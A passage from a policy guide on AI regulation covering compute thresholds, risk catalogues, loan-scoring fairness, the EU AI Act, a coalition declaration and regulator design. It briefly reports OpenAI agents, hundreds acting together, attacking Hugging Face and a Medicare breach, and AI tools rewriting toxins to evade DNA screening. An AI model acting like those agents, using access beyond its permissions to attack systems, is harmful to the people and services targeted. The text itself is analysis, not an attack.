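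The gap for biological design tools is more worrying, because the harm could be as large as anything a frontier model might cause. Screening DNA orders may be a better way to close it than regulating the tools themselves, since whoever designs a toxin still has to make it, and many would need to order DNA. In 2025 a team led by Microsoft researchers showed that AI tools could rewrite known toxins so that DNA sellers' screening software missed many of them. The software's makers then updated it to catch most of the rewritten versions. Screening helps whichever tool someone used, including an open-weight model that no regulator can recall.

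Frontier proposals leave a different kind of gap for agents, because they all cover agents only through the underlying model. The Hugging Face attack also depended on what OpenAI's agents could connect to, so a law that approved the model but ignored its permissions would have missed part of the problem.

### Three compute limits and the systems below them

A single measure, such as training compute, can miss a lot. MIRI's draft would ban new training above 10²⁴ FLOP, the EU presumes that a model poses systemic risk above 10²⁵, and California's law starts at 10²⁶.

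A common rule of thumb puts the compute used in pre-training at six operations for each parameter and each fragment of training text:

training FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × fragments

Meta trained Llama 3.1-405B, which has 405 billion parameters, on about 15.6 trillion tokens (fragments of text). Its training compute was therefore about 6 × (4.05 × 10¹¹) × (1.56 × 10¹³) ≈ 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which matches Epoch AI's figure.

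OpenAI and xAI haven't published enough to do the same for GPT-4 and Grok-3, so Epoch estimated those partly from the hardware and how long it ran. Its figure for Grok-3, 4.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP, is at least plausible. A hundred thousand H100 chips, each doing 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, would reach it in about 133 days, and xAI had that many chips in its Memphis data centre and was adding more.

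The last two rows of the table describe invented systems. One is a small chatbot with 7 billion parameters, trained on 2 trillion fragments of text. The other is a loan-scoring model trained on 100 facts about each of a million past borrowers, with 100 passes through the records.

| System | Training FLOP | MIRI limit (10²⁴) | EU line (10²⁵) | California line (10²⁶) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok-3 | 4.6 × 10²⁶ | 460 times the limit | 46 times | 4.6 times |
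| Llama 3.1-405B | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | 38 times | 3.8 times | Below |
| GPT-4 | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | 21 times | 2.1 times | Below |
| DeepSeek-R1 | About 4 × 10²⁴ | 4 times | Below | Below |
| Small chatbot | 8.4 × 10²² | Below | Below | Below |
| Loan-scoring model | 6 × 10¹⁰ | Below | Below | Below |

Grok-3 exceeds all three compute thresholds. GPT-4, the model that prompted the 2023 pause letter, exceeds the EU's and MIRI's but used only about a fifth of the compute needed to fall under California's law. A laptop could train the loan model in a few seconds at most, and MIRI's threshold is about 17 trillion times the compute that takes. A threshold low enough to cover the loan model would also cover many ordinary spreadsheet calculations.

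Some of the systems below all three lines are plainly dangerous. In 2022, scientists at Collaborations Pharmaceuticals reported that they had set their drug-discovery software to look for toxic molecules instead of avoiding them. In under six hours on the company's own server, it proposed 40,000, including the nerve agent VX. The scientists didn't make any of them. Image generators can produce fake sexual pictures of real people, and the developer of Stable Diffusion 3, a good generator, reported training it with less than 10²³ FLOP.

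The largest biology models are an exception. EvolutionaryScale reported training its protein model ESM3 with 1.07 × 10²⁴ FLOP, just over MIRI's limit. Legislators could set a lower limit for such tools, as President Biden's 2023 order on AI did with a reporting threshold of 10²³ operations for models trained mainly on biological sequences. Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

Outsiders' estimates of compute are also too uncertain to classify some models near a threshold. For some closed models, Epoch has to infer compute from test scores. When it tried this on models whose compute it knew, it was wrong by a factor of 2.2 on average. Its estimate for Claude 3 Opus is 1.6 × 10²⁵, and an error of that size in either direction would put the true figure between about 0.7 and 3.5 × 10²⁵, so outsiders can't tell whether the model is over the EU's threshold. Anthropic knows the figure, which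 is one reason to require companies to report it.

More compute doesn't reliably mean more ability, either. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* notes that Grok 4 was the largest training run Epoch knew of, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, but testers did not find it markedly better than smaller models such as GPT-5. Lawyers and researchers also disagree about whether to count later training and the compute used to run a model, according to *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025). The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face would have had the same training compute whether one copy was running or a thousand.

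The same review calls compute thresholds an "initial filter", which seems about right. They are an easy way to decide which large models deserve a closer look, as long as nobody assumes that every model below the threshold is safe.

### What the MIT catalogues contain

Researchers at MIT and their partners have tried to list all the AI risks and remedies that people have proposed. Their AI Risk Repository began in 2024 with over 700 risks collected from existing frameworks. According to MIT CSAIL, even the most thorough framework had missed about 30% of the risks found across all of them. The MIT AI Risk Repository's *Repository Update* (2025) reports that the list had passed 1,700 entries by December 2025. Many entries overlap, so the total mostly reflects the different ways people have divided up the subject.

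In *Mapping AI Risk Mitigations*, Saeri, Lloyd George and colleagues (2025) extracted 831 remedies from 13 well-known documents and sorted all but 16 of the remedies into four groups.

| Group | Measures | Share | Largest type within it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operations, such as testing and monitoring | 295 | 36% | Testing and auditing (127) |
| Governance and oversight within organisations | 248 | 30% | Risk management (125) |
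| Transparency and accountability | 171 | 21% | Disclosing risks (44) |
| Technical measures and security | 101 | 12% | Safety engineering (38) |

Only nine of the 831 measures are ways to align a model, which is the problem that worries Yudkowsky and Bengio most. But such counts are weak evidence of importance. Two documents, one from America's standards institute and one from the British government, supplied 373 of the measures, or 45%, so the totals partly reflect which documents had the longest lists. Saeri and colleagues also didn't judge whether any of the measures work.

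Their catalogue is more useful for seeing what its sources leave out. The 13 documents mainly cover frontier AI, with much less on what regulators, buyers, users or affected communities could do. Many measures are listed without the risk they should reduce, so someone worried about loan scoring could read the whole list without learning which ones apply. *When AI Fails, What Works?* (2026) also criticises the catalogue for taking its categories from published frameworks rather than real incidents, and extends them with measures that people took after something had gone wrong.

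*Mapping the AI Governance Landscape* (2026), from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), describes a related project in which CSET and MIT researchers compared AI risks with over 1,000 governance documents from governments and other bodies. Security weaknesses and privacy are among the most widely covered subjects. Risks from several AI systems interacting and the centralisation of power are among the least covered, according to MIT AI Risk Repository's *AI Governance Map*. The limited coverage of interacting systems looks unfortunate after a summer in which hundreds of agents organised an attack together. The results are only indicative, though, because most of the documents are American and a language model classified them.

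Being mentioned in a document doesn't mean much anyway. The forum post *Most AI governance doesn't govern* scored 21 laws, company policies and declarations against eight areas of risk. In 58% of the 168 combinations the document didn't address the risk, in 30% it only mentioned it, and in 2% it had both substantial rules and a way to enforce them. These are one person's scores, and many of the gaps are harmless. For example, Anthropic's safety policy doesn't need to cover everything the EU AI Act does. A low average would be a problem only if every document that applied to a given company left out the same risks.

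### Why nobody has filled the gaps

Some gaps persist because no institution has authority over all of AI. Mengesha points out that governments, AI companies, cloud providers and the operators of essential services each control only part of what a good crisis response would need. In the United States, bank regulators handle credit, the Food and Drug Administration handles medical devices, and the Pentagon handles weapons. A president could combine some of these powers by order, but combining most of them would take an act of Congress, and the committees that oversee each agency rarely volunteer to give up jurisdiction.

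People also want different things, and better evidence won't always settle which they should have. In loan scoring, for example, suppose 50 of every 100 applicants in group A would fail to repay, and 20 of every 100 in group B. In each group, a lender's model rejects 80% of the people who wouldn't repay, and 80% of the people it rejects wouldn't have repaid, so it seems fair to both groups.

| | Group A | Group B |
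|---|---|---|
| Would not repay | 50 | 20 |
| Rejected correctly | 40 | 16 |
| Rejected wrongly | 10 | 4 |
| Would repay | 50 | 80 |
| Share of good borrowers rejected | 20% | 5% |

A reliable borrower in group A is four times as likely to be turned away as one in group B. The lender could equalise those rejection rates, but then either a rejection would indicate a different risk of default in each group, or the model would catch a different share of bad loans in each. Jon Kleinberg and colleagues proved in 2016 that, outside special cases, no score can be fair in all these ways at once when the groups repay at different rates. Somebody has to choose which kind of fairness to prioritise, and a method for evaluating frontier models won't help them make that choice.

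Companion chatbots raise a different conflict. Checking users' ages would help keep children away from them, but it means collecting identity documents from adults.

AI is changing so fast that it is hard to keep even existing rules aimed at the right systems. Grok-3, released in February 2025, was the first model that Epoch AI estimated was trained with over 10²⁶ FLOP. Epoch AI projects that, if trends continue, there will be about 30 such models by the start of 2027 and over 200 by the start of 2030. California's 10²⁶ FLOP threshold would then cover many models that are no longer near the frontier.

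A threshold meant to pick out the most advanced models has to rise as companies train larger ones, as Epoch AI's *Tracking large-scale AI models* suggests, while one meant to keep everyone below a dangerous level of ability has to fall as training methods improve. Legislators can't serve both purposes for long with a single number in a statute. The European Commission can change its threshold and add individual models below it, which is more practical than asking a parliament to vote every year.

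### Two attempts at breadth

The EU AI Act covers more kinds of AI than any other law in this guide, but it works more like several connected laws than one. It bans a few uses, such as social scoring, sets strict duties for high-risk uses such as hiring and credit, and requires chatbots to disclose that they are AI. General-purpose models have their own chapter, with the duties and fines described earlier. The Commission supervises those models, while national authorities enforce most of the rest of the Act.

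The EU AI Act also shows how a broad law can fall behind. The Commission's original proposal of April 2021 had no separate rules for general-purpose models. Negotiators added them later, and they became urgent when OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. The Act still has no chapter on agents, and it excludes two of the most dangerous kinds of AI, military systems and tools made solely for scientific research. Lawmakers left out military systems because governments guard their control of defence, and research tools because scientists would otherwise face paperwork for every experiment.

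*The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026) tries to be broad in a different way, by bringing together people with different concerns. About 90 political, community and other leaders met in New Orleans in January, and the organisers chose not to invite the big AI companies. Hardin (2026) reports in *“This is What it Means to be Pro-Human” Declares Broad Coalition* that the coalition includes faith groups, conservative media figures and labour unions. More than 900 people and 313 organisations have signed the declaration.

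Its 33 short clauses go well beyond the ban on superintelligence. Signatories want companies to test chatbots before release, as drug companies test medicines, to see whether they increase suicidal thoughts. They want criminal penalties for executives responsible for catastrophic harm or for prohibited systems aimed at children. They also oppose AI monopolies, government bailouts and legal personhood for AI.

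A few of the declaration's proposals are close to workable rules. A regulator could require the chatbot test next year and define what counts as failing. Others, such as the clause that AI should "empower, rather than enfeeble" its users, would give an inspector nothing to measure. The declaration has no means of enforcement and doesn't say which agency should carry out the proposals.

Its coverage is also uneven. Companion chatbots get most of a section, but the text never mentions open-weight models, and it's unclear how the required off-switch would work on a model that thousands of people have downloaded. The text forbids AI that can control weapons of mass destruction but doesn't address tools that could help design them. It also doesn't mention bias or discrimination, so a job applicant unfairly rejected by software would have to rely on general clauses about data rights and liability.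 The AFL-CIO Tech Institute, which belongs to America's largest federation of unions, supported "the spirit" of the principles and attached its own list, which includes workers' civil rights. Perhaps a coalition that includes both Steve Bannon and Susan Rice could agree more easily on children and superintelligence than on discrimination.

### One regulator or several

The case for a single AI regulator is strongest for general-purpose models. If one model gives medical advice, writes software and screens job applicants, a company could face three regulators with different definitions. Each regulator might assume that another was checking the model itself. Few people know how to evaluate frontier models, so spreading those people across a dozen agencies would leave most agencies with none. Some incidents would also cross agency boundaries, such as Mengesha's example of a cyberattack that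 disables safety procedures in a biology laboratory.

But most of the work in regulating a loan model is about loans. A bank examiner is already qualified to judge a lender, and knowing how to test whether Claude helps with pathogens doesn't especially qualify someone to do so. A single agency would also have to decide which harms to address first, and people whose concerns ranked lower would have no other agency to turn to. Its failures would also affect oversight of other kinds of AI, whereas the turmoil at the federal testing centre didn't halt work on credit and medical devices.

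Arms control offers a precedent for separate agreements, as Scher and colleagues note. The statute of the International Atomic Energy Agency dates from 1956, the treaty against spreading nuclear weapons took effect in 1970, and the United States and the Soviet Union signed the START treaty on their own arsenals in 1991. Governments could agree on some issues before settling the rest. A protocol banning one narrow type of weapon, lasers designed to blind people permanently, might be a better model for autonomous weapons than any law on chatbots.

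MIRI's draft doesn't put everything under one body either, although it proposes the most drastic restrictions in this guide. Scher and colleagues would centralise "only those few functions which must be centralized", such as setting the limits on training. They would let the central body make exceptions for medical technology and self-driving vehicles. They also concede that their definition of AI may be too broad, and that someone would have to narrow it to exclude spellcheckers.

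Separate regimes need connections, or some problems won't be handled by any of them. Mengesha finds useful examples in other fields. American agencies responsible for a sector, such as energy, regularly bring its companies together to share warnings. International health rules require governments to report certain outbreaks within a fixed time, even while the facts are uncertain. The IAEA has standard terms for classifying nuclear incidents, so officials don't have to argue about words during an emergency. Mengesha acknowledges that AI would be harder, because its incidents often don't fit neat categories and the other systems took decades to build. But a shared incident form and one office to receive it wouldn't take decades to set up, and such an office might have got OpenAI's report of the Medicare breach to the right people sooner.

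The regulation of real vehicles in the United States shows how this can work. One agency certifies aircraft, another sets safety standards for cars, and the Coast Guard inspects ships. The National Transportation Safety Board investigates serious accidents involving all three, along with trains and pipelines. Because it can't make rules, it has less reason to defend them when they fail. It sends its recommendations to whichever agency can act on them.

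People can learn from an accident only if someone survives to investigate it. Anyone who thinks a superintelligence's first serious failure would leave no survivors will want a single authority, preferably an international one, to approve frontier training in advance. That conclusion is reasonable given their premises, but it doesn't require the same authority to supervise loan software.
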